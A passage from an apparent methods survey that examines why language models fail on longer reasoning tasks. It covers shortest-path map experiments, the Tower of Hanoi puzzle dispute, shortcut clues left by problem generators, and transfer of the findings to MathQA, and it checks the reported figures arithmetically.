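Tong and colleagues split each long test path into two parts, both within the training limit of 20 steps, and had the model solve the parts as separate questions. Let L mean that the model solves the whole path, and B that it solves both parts. It either solves both parts or it doesn't, so

P(L) = P(L and B) + P(L and not B).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(L and B) is P(L given B) × P(B). Substituting this gives a form of the law of total probability:

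P(L) = P(L given B) × P(B) + P(L and not B).

Hardness accumulation would lower P(B), because the model would fail more of the parts. Recursive instability would lower P(L given B), the success rate on long paths whose parts the model can solve. These are the results for the strongest model:

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path solved, P(L) | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| A single part solved | 0.920 | 0.893 |
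| Both parts solved, P(B) | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Whole path solved, given that both parts are | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| Whole path solved, but not both parts | 0.082 | 0.061 |

The chance of solving both parts is close to the square of the chance of solving one (0.920² is 0.846), so failures on the two parts seem roughly independent.

In the right-hand column, 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 gives the reported 0.530. In the left-hand column, 0.811 × 0.846 + 0.082 gives 0.768, which is 0.006 below the reported 0.774. Rounding could explain only about 0.002 of that gap, so one of the figures may be slightly wrong, or the figures may come from different samples of paths. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

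### Dividing up the fall

Success falls by 0.244 from the shorter group to the longer one. Changing the terms one at a time shows how much each contributes. Lowering P(B) first, from 0.846 to 0.796, reduces success by 0.811 × 0.050, or about 0.04. Then lowering P(L given B) from 0.811 to 0.589 reduces it by 0.796 × 0.222, or about 0.18. The last term falls by about 0.02. The remaining 0.006 is the discrepancy in the left-hand column.

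The order of the changes makes a small difference, as it did for coverage and diversity. If P(L given B) changes first, worse joining accounts for 0.19 of the fall and worse parts for 0.03. Joining accounts for most of the fall in either order.

Even this may overstate the role of the parts, because failing a part makes success on the whole path less likely but does not rule it out. In the shorter group, the model failed at least one part of 15.4% of the paths and still solved 53% of those paths as a whole (0.082 / 0.154). In the longer group, it failed at least one part of 20.4% of the paths and solved 30% of those (0.061 / 0.204). Allowing for this, the rise in failed parts lowers overall success by only about 0.014. Nearly all the rest of the fall comes from the model solving fewer whole paths in the longer group even when it did equally well on the parts.

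This supports Tong and colleagues' conclusion that hardness accumulation plays a minor role, but it also raises doubt about the word "recursive". A model that solved a long path by solving its parts and joining them should not succeed when it fails one of the parts. The model may have taken a different shortest route that avoids the point where the researchers split the path, or it may not work in parts at all.

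It would also help to split paths of 10 to 20 steps in the same way. If P(L given B) is close to 1 for those paths, 0.811 is already a clear decline just beyond the training range.

### Three candidate mechanisms

Recursive instability describes where the failure occurs but not the mechanism behind it. Asking for the two parts separately is an intervention in Boman's sense. For paths of 31 to 40 steps, the model solves both parts 79.6% of the time and the whole path 53.0% of the time. But the split also gives the model a point on the route, keeps each answer short, and brings the destination within 20 steps. Any of these could explain the improvement.

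One candidate cause is the position encoding, the part of a transformer that represents the order of the tokens. The map models use rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a one-layer model with rotary encoding stayed nearly perfect well beyond its training lengths, while the same model with a learned code for each position fell to near chance at the first unseen length. This result favors rotary encoding, but the task was very small. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that different tasks need different encodings. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes position encodings as a plausible cause of failures at unseen lengths and notes that models without them have often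 done better.

Pretraining included long walks, so the map models had already been trained on large distances between tokens. But in shortest-path training, they never had to connect a move with a destination named much more than 20 tokens earlier. Tong and colleagues used one architecture throughout, so their results can't show whether this matters. The direct test is to train otherwise identical models with other position encodings, or with none, and compare their success on long paths.

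A second possible cause is the stopping decision. The model has to write the destination and an end marker when it finishes, and in training it always did so within 20 moves. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, studied the choice of what to write separately from the decision to stop. They trained small recurrent networks on long strings of nested brackets, some networks with an end marker and others without, and tested them on strings about ten times longer. The score measured only whether the networks chose the right closing bracket, so stopping too early could not lower it. With brackets nested up to six deep, the networks trained with an end marker scored 0.68 and those trained without one scored 0.98.

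Learning when to stop had therefore made the networks worse at producing the rest of the output. Newman and colleagues found that the internal states of networks trained with the marker depended more on position in the string and became disordered beyond the training lengths. Leaving out the marker also helped on SCAN's length test, but helped less consistently in German-to-English translation.

The same comparison would work on the maps. One model would train as usual, and another without the closing destination and end marker. At test time, the researcher would prevent both from stopping, cut each route at the known shortest length, and check whether it reached the destination. If this helped the ordinary model, early stopping was a direct cause of its failures. If the other model did even better, learning to stop had also affected the ordinary model's moves.

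The third possible cause is that the model has learned to expect short paths. Because it trained only on paths of up to 20 steps, it may have no good internal representation of a destination 35 steps away and may treat it as a nearer one. To test this, a researcher could supply the first 15 correct moves of a 35-step path and let the model continue. The destination would then be 20 steps away, which is within the training range, but the whole answer would still be 35 moves long. If the model now did about as well as on an ordinary 20-step path, the starting distance was probably the problem. If it still failed, the researcher could ask a new question from the current location, without the earlier moves in the text. Success on the new question would make position encoding or stopping the more likely cause.

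These tests are worth running even when a theory predicts the failure, because the theory may be wrong about the cause. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do. Several predict that transformers will fail at parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones) because the architecture can't express the solution. The small transformers did fail, but they couldn't even fit their training data, so the cause was probably that training didn't find a solution, rather than that the architecture couldn't express one.

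Other architectures can apparently handle long paths. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) mentions earlier work in which graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, learned a standard shortest-path algorithm that works at any length. The task itself therefore doesn't prevent length scaling. But the comparison is uneven because these networks receive the map as input, while the transformers have to remember it.

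### Reading the remaining distance inside the model

Tong and colleagues also looked for signs that the model tracks how far it still has to go. They used a probe, a small separate network that predicts a property from the model's internal activity. The probe sorted the remaining distance into ten two-step classes, from 1–2 to 19–20. They trained it on paths from the training map and tested it on a separate map. Its accuracy was 36% at layer 0, the first layer, and peaked at 86% at layer 5. Random guessing would be 10% accurate if the classes were equally common.

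The result on a separate map suggests that the model represents distance, or something closely related to it, in a similar way on different maps, which would help explain why it does so well on new maps. The evidence is weaker than the 86% suggests, because the probe has a nonlinear layer and Tong and colleagues did not find a linear probe that worked well. The model might represent only its current location and the destination, and the probe might compute the distance from them. Running the same probe on the model before fine-tuning would be a useful check, because equally high accuracy there would mean that fine-tuning had not added the representation.

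The probe also covers only distances of 1 to 20 steps, the range in which the model succeeds. A probe for 21 to 40 steps could show whether the estimate becomes inaccurate, and whether this happens before the model makes a wrong move.

Even that would be a correlation. To show that the model uses the estimate, a researcher would have to alter the estimate and see whether the model's moves change. In a related experiment, Li et al. (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, switched off particular attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to use, while a model was reasoning. This consistently improved performance on problems that needed more reasoning steps, so those heads helped cause some of the failures.

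### How the routes go wrong

Tong and colleagues found that the valid-path rate, which accepts detours, was nearly perfect at trained lengths but also fell substantially on longer paths. The model therefore has trouble reaching distant destinations by any route, not just by the best one.

The mix of errors also changes with path length. On paths of 10 to 20 steps, 80% of the SFT model's failures were detours and 20% were routes that never arrived. On paths of 40 to 50 steps, the two were about equally common. Early stopping can directly explain only the routes that never arrived, so it accounts for at most about half of the failures on the longest paths.

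Detours can become more common even as their share of failures falls. Within the training range, the model fails less than 10% of the time, so detours, at 80% of those failures, make up less than 8% of all answers. The strongest model fails at least 47% of the time on 31-to-40-step paths. If this model fails at least that often on 40-to-50-step paths, detours, at 45% of those failures, make up at least 21% of all answers. The percentages for short paths may also rest on very few cases, since shares of exactly 80% and 20% could come from only five failures.

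Each failed route has just one label, which can hide a second problem, such as an illegal move on a route that also never arrives. A single label can also distort results. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row, numbering each one, adding two numbers and flagging codes that had appeared before. The first scoring program gave each line a single error label. Once the record count was wrong, the program labeled every later line a counting error, even if the sum was also wrong. Serval replaced it with a program that scores each component separately. The word-problem checker of Zhang and colleagues also distinguishes between steps that used the wrong quantities and steps that got the wrong value.

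The timing of the first mistake would be even more informative on the maps. A program can calculate the remaining distance after each move, and the first mistake is the first move that doesn't reduce it by one. On a 35-step path, the model makes its first 15 moves while the destination is more than 20 steps away, and its last 15 after it has written 20 moves. First mistakes concentrated near the beginning would suggest trouble with distant destinations, while first mistakes near the end would suggest a problem with position encoding or stopping.

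For such comparisons, Serval recommends the hazard, the chance of an error at a given step if there has been none so far. The share of runs without an error falls over time even if this chance stays constant, so a falling success curve does not show that a model is getting worse. In Serval's task, the hazard for recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.0019 before step 200 to 0.011 after it, but the rise alone does not identify the cause. Codes that repeated after 150 or 300 steps could appear only late in the run, and misses did not increase for codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps. The late errors came from long-distance repeats and from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as old.

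### Separating execution from planning

On the maps, the model has to choose a route and write it down in the same moves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) divide a long task into planning, which is deciding what steps to take, execution, which is carrying them out, and the knowledge the steps require. They give the model the plan and the knowledge, so only execution can fail.

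The task uses a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when it had to answer without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

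Sinha and colleagues also tested the operations separately. Models looked up numbers and added pairs almost without error over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and the decline was worse when they also had to look the numbers up. As on the maps, the separate operations were much easier than the combined task, but this comparison identifies the difficulty more specifically as keeping track of a changing value while looking up new ones.

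If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is then about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with a step accuracy of 99% has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising the accuracy to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps. A small improvement on single steps can therefore allow much longer tasks. We can also use the formula to roughly check the map results. If 25 and 35 steps are typical of the two groups, a constant error rate per move would lower success from 0.774 to about 0.70. Success actually fell to 0.530, so mistakes seem to become more frequent on longer paths.

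Accuracy on each turn also fell in the running-total task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text accounts for part of the drop. Adding errors lowered accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show self-conditioning.

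Self-conditioning can't explain why the map models find fewer shortest paths, because a single wasted move makes a route too long before the model has any earlier mistake to condition on. It could still explain how a small detour turns into a route that never reaches the destination. A researcher could test this by inserting one wasted move into a correct route and measuring how often the model still arrives.

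Written reasoning also had a large effect when models received all the words at once. Even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn without it. OpenAI's GPT-5, using written reasoning, added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and the figures measure only one simple kind of execution, but they are a reason to test map models that can write out intermediate steps.

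Other tasks lead to different diagnoses. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also supplied the plan, but they asked for each move of a puzzle in a separate request that contained only the current position, so the model did not have to write one long answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini made few errors on any step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, most steps were almost error-free, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. The model then fails on longer puzzles because they contain hard steps, a cause close to the hardness accumulation that Tong and colleagues found to be minor on the maps. Having the model write several moves ahead improved its accuracy on the hardest steps, so a step can be easier as part of a longer answer than alone.

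*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes failure to planning instead. In environments with fixed, known rules, models that chose one step at a time made short-sighted choices early on and rarely recovered, while explicit lookahead helped considerably. This doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues, who showed that execution can fail by itself. They had removed planning from their task, so they did not test how well models plan.

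Length alone does not always cause failure either. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if A, then B", and most remained nearly perfect. However, the correct answer was always "True", so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. In another test, where the rules contradicted each other and the correct answer was "Indeterminate", models without special training in reasoning scored almost zero.

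A researcher could make a similar separation on the maps by training a model on questions that name a location halfway along the route, still with paths of at most 20 steps, and then testing it on longer paths. Unlike the split into two questions, this would give the model part of the plan but still require the whole route in one answer. If success on long paths rose to about 80%, the rate for solving both parts separately, the main problem would be choosing the route. If it stayed near 53%, the model would be failing to carry out a route even when given part of the plan.

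## Checking that the environment did not produce the failure

Before looking for a cause inside a model, a researcher has to check that the environment did not cause the failure. A puzzle may have no solution, or the correct answer may be too long for the model to write. Either problem would raise the failure rate regardless of the model's ability, so the experiment would lose its internal validity.

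The best-known dispute of this kind concerns four puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used after their AIME comparison left two possible explanations. They published the results in June 2025. Critics blamed many of the failures on the puzzles, and the researchers responded in a revised version of the paper.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers stand in a row with an empty space between the colors. They have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other color, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.

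In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

A simulator carried out each model's list of moves and recorded the first illegal one. A solution didn't have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move counted as failure. The researchers tested the Claude and DeepSeek pairs from the AIME comparison, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model could use up to 64,000 tokens and answered each puzzle 25 times. All of these models were available by mid-2025 and are far behind today's best.

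The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles but fell behind on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also started to use fewer tokens, although they were mostly well below the limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

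In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the result as a sign that models like Claude and o3 were very unlikely to lead to human-level AI. He also conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks. That makes the failure poor evidence that a system can't reason at all, but it gives no reason to think that the puzzles caused the failure.

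### Crossings that nobody could make

A River Crossing puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs with two seats in the boat, up to five pairs with three seats, and any number of pairs with four or more. Shojaee and colleagues used two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for everything larger, so all their puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that models scored zero on these puzzles whatever they wrote, and would have done so even if they had proved that no solution exists.

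This objection is correct, and the revised paper leaves those puzzles out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that accuracy had already mostly collapsed by three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the first error came as early as move 4. The failures on the remaining puzzles are real, so the correction changes little for the models they tested.

Impossible puzzles can also distort measurements of how much a model reasons. In an example from *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a model had to move 18 disks so that the number of moves each disk made followed the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). This is impossible whether the sequence starts with the largest disk or the smallest. In the first case, the second-largest disk may move only once, but it has to move off the largest disk and then back on top of it. In the second, the smallest disk may move only once, but it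 has to move many more times. The model wrote that the task might be impossible, then repeated the same sentence about "missing a key insight" over and over. Counting those tokens as effort on a hard problem would overstate how much the model reasoned.

### Counting the tokens

Lawsen also argued that long solutions might not fit within the output limit. At an assumed ten tokens per move, the list of moves for N disks needs about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens:

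| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. The limit appears to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, so even 12 disks may be too many. A model that wrote the 12-disk solution once while reasoning and again as its answer would need about 82,000 tokens. With eight disks, it could write out the whole solution 25 times within the limit. The limit would therefore cause failures at 13 or more disks and may cause those at 12, but it can't explain a collapse at seven or eight.

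Lawsen corrected a calculation in an earlier version of the comment and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit. The earlier version wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list so far after every move. On that assumption, the total would grow with the square of the number of moves and reach about 81,000 tokens at seven disks. This made the objection look decisive, because the collapse began close to that point.

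Lawsen's remaining argument is that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model broke off its list with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Lost in Context* (2026) has since used Tower of Hanoi to study related behavior, which it calls "context anxiety". Early stopping may explain some of the failures, but it does not explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found, because a model that only stops early leaves a list that is correct but incomplete. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255 (another passage of the paper puts it near 50), when the model had written only about 400 tokens of its list. The revised paper also drops all puzzles with more than 12 disks, which is consistent with the calculation.

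### Long lists and small errors

Even when a model has plenty of space for its answer, a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long list, as in the running-total task. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts and the eight-disk puzzle in 8%, without any sudden change in how it reasons.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a version of this objection by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. This amounts to greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, so there are no unlucky draws. The collapse remained. R1 failed at eight disks, whereas with ordinary sampling it scored 18.2% at eight and zero at nine. The test is weaker than it looks, because the most probable token can also be wrong, and such errors still add up over a long list. There is also only one standard puzzle for each number of disks, so at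 temperature zero a model should write much the same answer every time, and the comparison may amount to a single answer per size.

The position of the first error is more informative. If errors came at a constant rate per move, and half of the eight-disk attempts had gone wrong by move 40, the chance of completing the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle would be about 58%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved that puzzle almost every time. Errors must therefore have come more often in the larger puzzle, so its greater number of moves does not fully explain the failures.

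Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, varied the length of the answer while keeping the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at ten disks, by asking only for the first c moves. They also numbered the disks in random order, which made a memorized solution useless, and gave the models a rule for finding which disk to move at each step. The rule is to write the number of the move in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still showed the same collapse as c grew.

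Their explanation is that small errors in attention build up across the text until they tip the model into a wrong token. These errors are related to one another, so multiplying a fixed success rate for each token fits the results poorly. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, it simplifies to

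accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)).

With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the noise rate never changes.

The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted when the model had to follow a fixed method. A good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, because a flexible curve can match many kinds of decline. Raju and Netrapalli also report that another assumption about how errors build up fits about as well. The experiment is more convincing than the formula. The models failed on long lists even when they had a simple rule to follow, so trouble finding a strategy can't be the only cause.

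### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing every move would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate, but the models could evidently express the method as code.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably common in the training data, so writing one reveals little about whether a model can work through the steps. They compare asking for the moves to a math exam that requires students to integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. That is a fair defense, but it also means that Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model can discover a strategy. Writing the program tests whether a model can state a method, which doesn't explain why it fails to carry the method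 out.

In the original study, Shojaee and colleagues also tested adding an algorithm to the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the collapse came at about the same point as before. They took this to mean that models have trouble following prescribed steps. That is a reasonable interpretation for Tower of Hanoi, but the Checker Jumping algorithm was a search that tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't specify which move is right, so the model still had to find the solution, and this result is not good evidence about following instructions.

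Lawsen found a smaller mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt required a solution in the minimum number of moves, while the simulator accepted any legal solution, so a model may have worked on a harder problem than the one it was scored on. The revised paper's prompt no longer includes this requirement.

### A replication with another model

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. For Tower of Hanoi, it asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was therefore short, but the model still failed consistently from around eight disks upward.

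This is further evidence against the output limit as an explanation. Accumulated errors could still explain the failure, because the model had to get every move right across all the requests. Starting from the middle of a puzzle may also be harder than starting from the beginning, since the model first has to work out how much of the plan has been carried out. Pushkin and Abbé, who supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time, had found few errors in o4-mini with up to 12 disks. The two studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

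Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked less well, and problems started at four disks. The pair usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

The River Crossing results were very different when the puzzles were solvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, and had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-seat boat. It easily solved puzzles with a two-seat boat, although the models Shojaee and colleagues tested had mostly failed at three pairs with a boat that size. Failing with so few pairs was therefore a real weakness of those models, but not of reasoning models in general, even in 2025.

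Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat is hard because it lies between small puzzles with intuitive solutions and larger ones with many solutions. That can't be right as stated, because by their own rule the larger puzzles with a three-seat boat have no solution. A simpler possibility is that five pairs is the most that can cross in a three-seat boat, which leaves little room for a wrong choice.

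### How newer models do

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro did well at River Crossing, while the other models often failed. At the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but solved higher levels of Checker Jumping than the other models did. No model was best at every puzzle, and most failed abruptly once a puzzle became large enough.

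It is hard to tell how many of these failures are real. Utsho and colleagues count an answer as a "collapse" if the model doesn't produce a complete, readable solution within its token budget, and they didn't raise the budget for harder puzzles. Lawsen had described this confound a year earlier. The program that checks their Checker Jumping solutions is also looser than the rules, because it lets a piece jump over one of its own color. That could only let wrong answers pass, so it doesn't explain any failures. Models released since then may well do better.

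### Which objections succeeded

The objection about impossible crossings was entirely right, and the one about output length was right for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. After Shojaee and colleagues removed both sets of puzzles, accuracy still collapsed at seven or eight disks. Asking for a program showed that the models could produce the correct method, but it did not explain why they made wrong moves.

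The finding has held up better than its interpretation as a "collapse", which suggests that a model stops being able to reason at a certain puzzle size. The program test and the results of Raju and Netrapalli make it more likely that the models knew the method and lost track while carrying it out. It is less clear how well that explanation applies to the other three puzzles, since models are less likely to have known a method for those.

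### Shortcuts left by the generator

Even when every problem has a solution and every answer fits, a generator can leave clues to the answers. A model may learn to use the clues, score very well, and then fail on problems without them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed how this happens. (They are a different group from the one that built the word problems.)

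Their problems give some facts and rules about a person, such as "Alice is smart" and "If smart, evil", and ask whether a statement about Alice follows. They trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to answer true or false. One generator drew the facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers. The other first decided which statements would be true and then drew facts and rules to match. Each could produce any problem in the class, but they produced some kinds more often than others. For problems that needed six steps of reasoning, the accuracies were:

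| Training problems | Tested on rules-first problems | Tested on answers-first problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | 69.2% | 99.0% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem in both sets. This proved that BERT was capable of a method that works on both, although it had learned a different one in training.

One clue was the number of rules, because the more rules a problem has, the more statements follow from them. In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. To test whether BERT used this clue, the researchers built a new rules-first training set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least up to 80 rules. The new set was the same size and had a similar mix of rule counts. BERT's accuracy on the answers-first problems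 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

The clue therefore caused part of the failure (Δ was about 11 percentage points), but most of the failure remained. Other clues may account for some of the rest. For instance, problems with longer rules are less often true, because a long rule needs more conditions to hold. Removing the clue about the number of rules required generating ten times as many problems and discarding most of them. Balancing even one particular combination of three clues would have required generating at least 55 times as many. Training BERT on a mixture of both kinds of problem didn't fix the failure either. It scored 95.6% on new problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the answers-first problems.

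The same kind of mistake is easy to make with models newer and larger than BERT, as the 100-pair crossing that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved shows. With four seats in the boat, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule that makes the puzzle difficult is never at risk of being broken. The routine takes 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. Solving this puzzle shows that the model can write out a long, repetitive list correctly, but it is poor evidence that the model can plan under constraints. The chains of rules from Islam and colleagues left an even simpler shortcut, because the correct answer was always "True".

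### Checks to make before blaming the model

- Run a solver on every problem. It would have found the impossible crossings, and it also catches slips in worked examples. Utsho and colleagues print a water-jug example that should end with 4 liters in one of the jugs but stops one pour too early, with 2 and 5.
- Work out how many tokens the longest correct answer needs, and allow extra for reasoning. Count answers that hit the limit separately from wrong ones.
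- Write a second generator for the same class of problems. For the shortest-path models, it could add long walls that force a route to lead away from the destination at first. A model that had only learned to head toward the destination would then fail.
- Use several random seeds and, where possible, several problems of each size. Even 25 failures in 25 independent attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 11%, and ten successes in ten with a rate as low as 74%. If the experiment involves training, train several models too.
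- Compare conditions where scores are well away from the floor and the ceiling. With ten disks, the models of Shojaee and colleagues scored about zero with or without the algorithm, so a modest benefit would not have shown up. A size at which they solved about half of the puzzles would have been a better test.

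## Testing whether a finding holds on real data and benchmarks

Researchers can establish why a model fails in a synthetic environment even if that environment is unlike anything outside it. To find out whether the same cause matters elsewhere, they have repeated experiments on natural data, scaled them up to larger models and ordinary text, and checked whether synthetic and real tests rank models in the same order.

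### The same choices on mathematics problems

On the maps, using training examples for more questions helped more than using them for more answers, and covering more locations helped more than adding combinations of the same ones. Tong and colleagues tested both choices on MathQA, a set of word problems, each with a short program for finding the answer. In one problem, the task is to find a park's area from the ratio of its sides, a cyclist's speed and the time needed to ride around the boundary. Its program has nine operations, including two divisions and five multiplications.

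In this experiment, the list of operations, regardless of order, takes the place of a location on the map. Coverage is the number of different lists in the training data, and diversity is the number of different orders in which the same operations appear. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on worked solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written. They used about 200 examples for probability problems and about 1,000 for each of two other categories, gain and physics. The accuracies were:

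| | Probability | Gain | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.729 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| One solution per question, high coverage | 0.792 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| One solution per question, high diversity | 0.792 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ten solutions per question | 0.771 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The order matches the maps in every category, except for a tie in probability. The probability scores are exactly what 35, 37 and 38 correct answers out of 48 would give, so the probability test set probably had 48 questions. If so, one question separates the strategy with ten solutions per question from the two better strategies, and three separate the original model from the best ones. A score of about 0.79 on 48 questions has a standard error of about 0.06, so the probability scores are almost no evidence about which strategy is best.

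The gain and physics test sets were probably larger. The 200 probability examples were half of those available, while 1,000 examples were about a fifth of the gain or physics problems, so gain and physics each had about 12 times as many problems. If their test sets are larger in the same proportion, each has about 600 questions. The 8-point gap between high coverage and high diversity in gain would then be more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, but the 3-point gap in physics would be only a little over one. The scores are rounded to two decimals, which would also fit 100 questions per category, and in that case even the 8-point gap could be chance. Because both models answered the same questions, counting those that only one model solved would give a more sensitive comparison.

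The high-diversity condition also doesn't quite match the definition of diversity. Tong and colleagues created it by including ten times as many questions for each list of operations, but those questions might all use the operations in the same order with different numbers, which adds practice but no diversity. Because the total number of questions was fixed, the condition also included only about a tenth as many lists. The comparison is therefore between broad and narrow training sets, and it can't isolate the effects of coverage and diversity, which the map experiment tried to separate.

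Coverage also means something different in MathQA. The test maps shared no locations with the training map, but MathQA's test questions come from the same category as its training questions, so a model with high coverage has probably trained on more of the operation lists that appear in the test. Scoring only the test questions whose lists were not in the training data would show whether the model had learned anything more general.

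The finding that adding questions helps more than adding solutions is easier to accept. It may be compatible with the opposite finding of Yu and colleagues, who saw no benefit from using more than 500 questions. With ten solutions per question, 1,000 examples cover only about 100 questions, which may be too few even if 500 are enough.

Tong and colleagues did not repeat the length or RL experiments with MathQA, and they point out that its problems offer no clean measure of novelty or greater length. The programs would still allow a rough test of length. A researcher could train on problems with up to four operations and test on longer ones, such as the park problem. Every operation in the test problems would need to appear in the training problems, because otherwise a failure might come from an unfamiliar operation.

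For RL, the closest evidence comes from an experiment that trained models on synthetic problems and tested them on real ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on rule-generated questions. In one set, the model reads articles about 25 invented people and has to find, for example, the nephew of a friend of someone who likes birdwatching. Another set came from GSM-Infinite, the generator that Zhang and colleagues adapted for their word problems. After training on 10,000 such questions, the models did better on five existing benchmarks that require combining facts from several passages. The smallest model's scores rose by 56% to 131% of their original values.

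SFT on generated solutions improved the models' scores on the synthetic questions but not on the real ones. With the maps, by contrast, SFT did at least as well as RL. The result fits the other studies in which RL had an advantage with models that already knew ordinary language. RL on real questions of the same kind worked better than RL on the synthetic ones. Kabra and colleagues show that a skill can transfer from invented worlds to real text, but a developer who wants to know why a model fails on real text would still have to vary the suspected cause in that text.

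### Canon layers and 64 larger models

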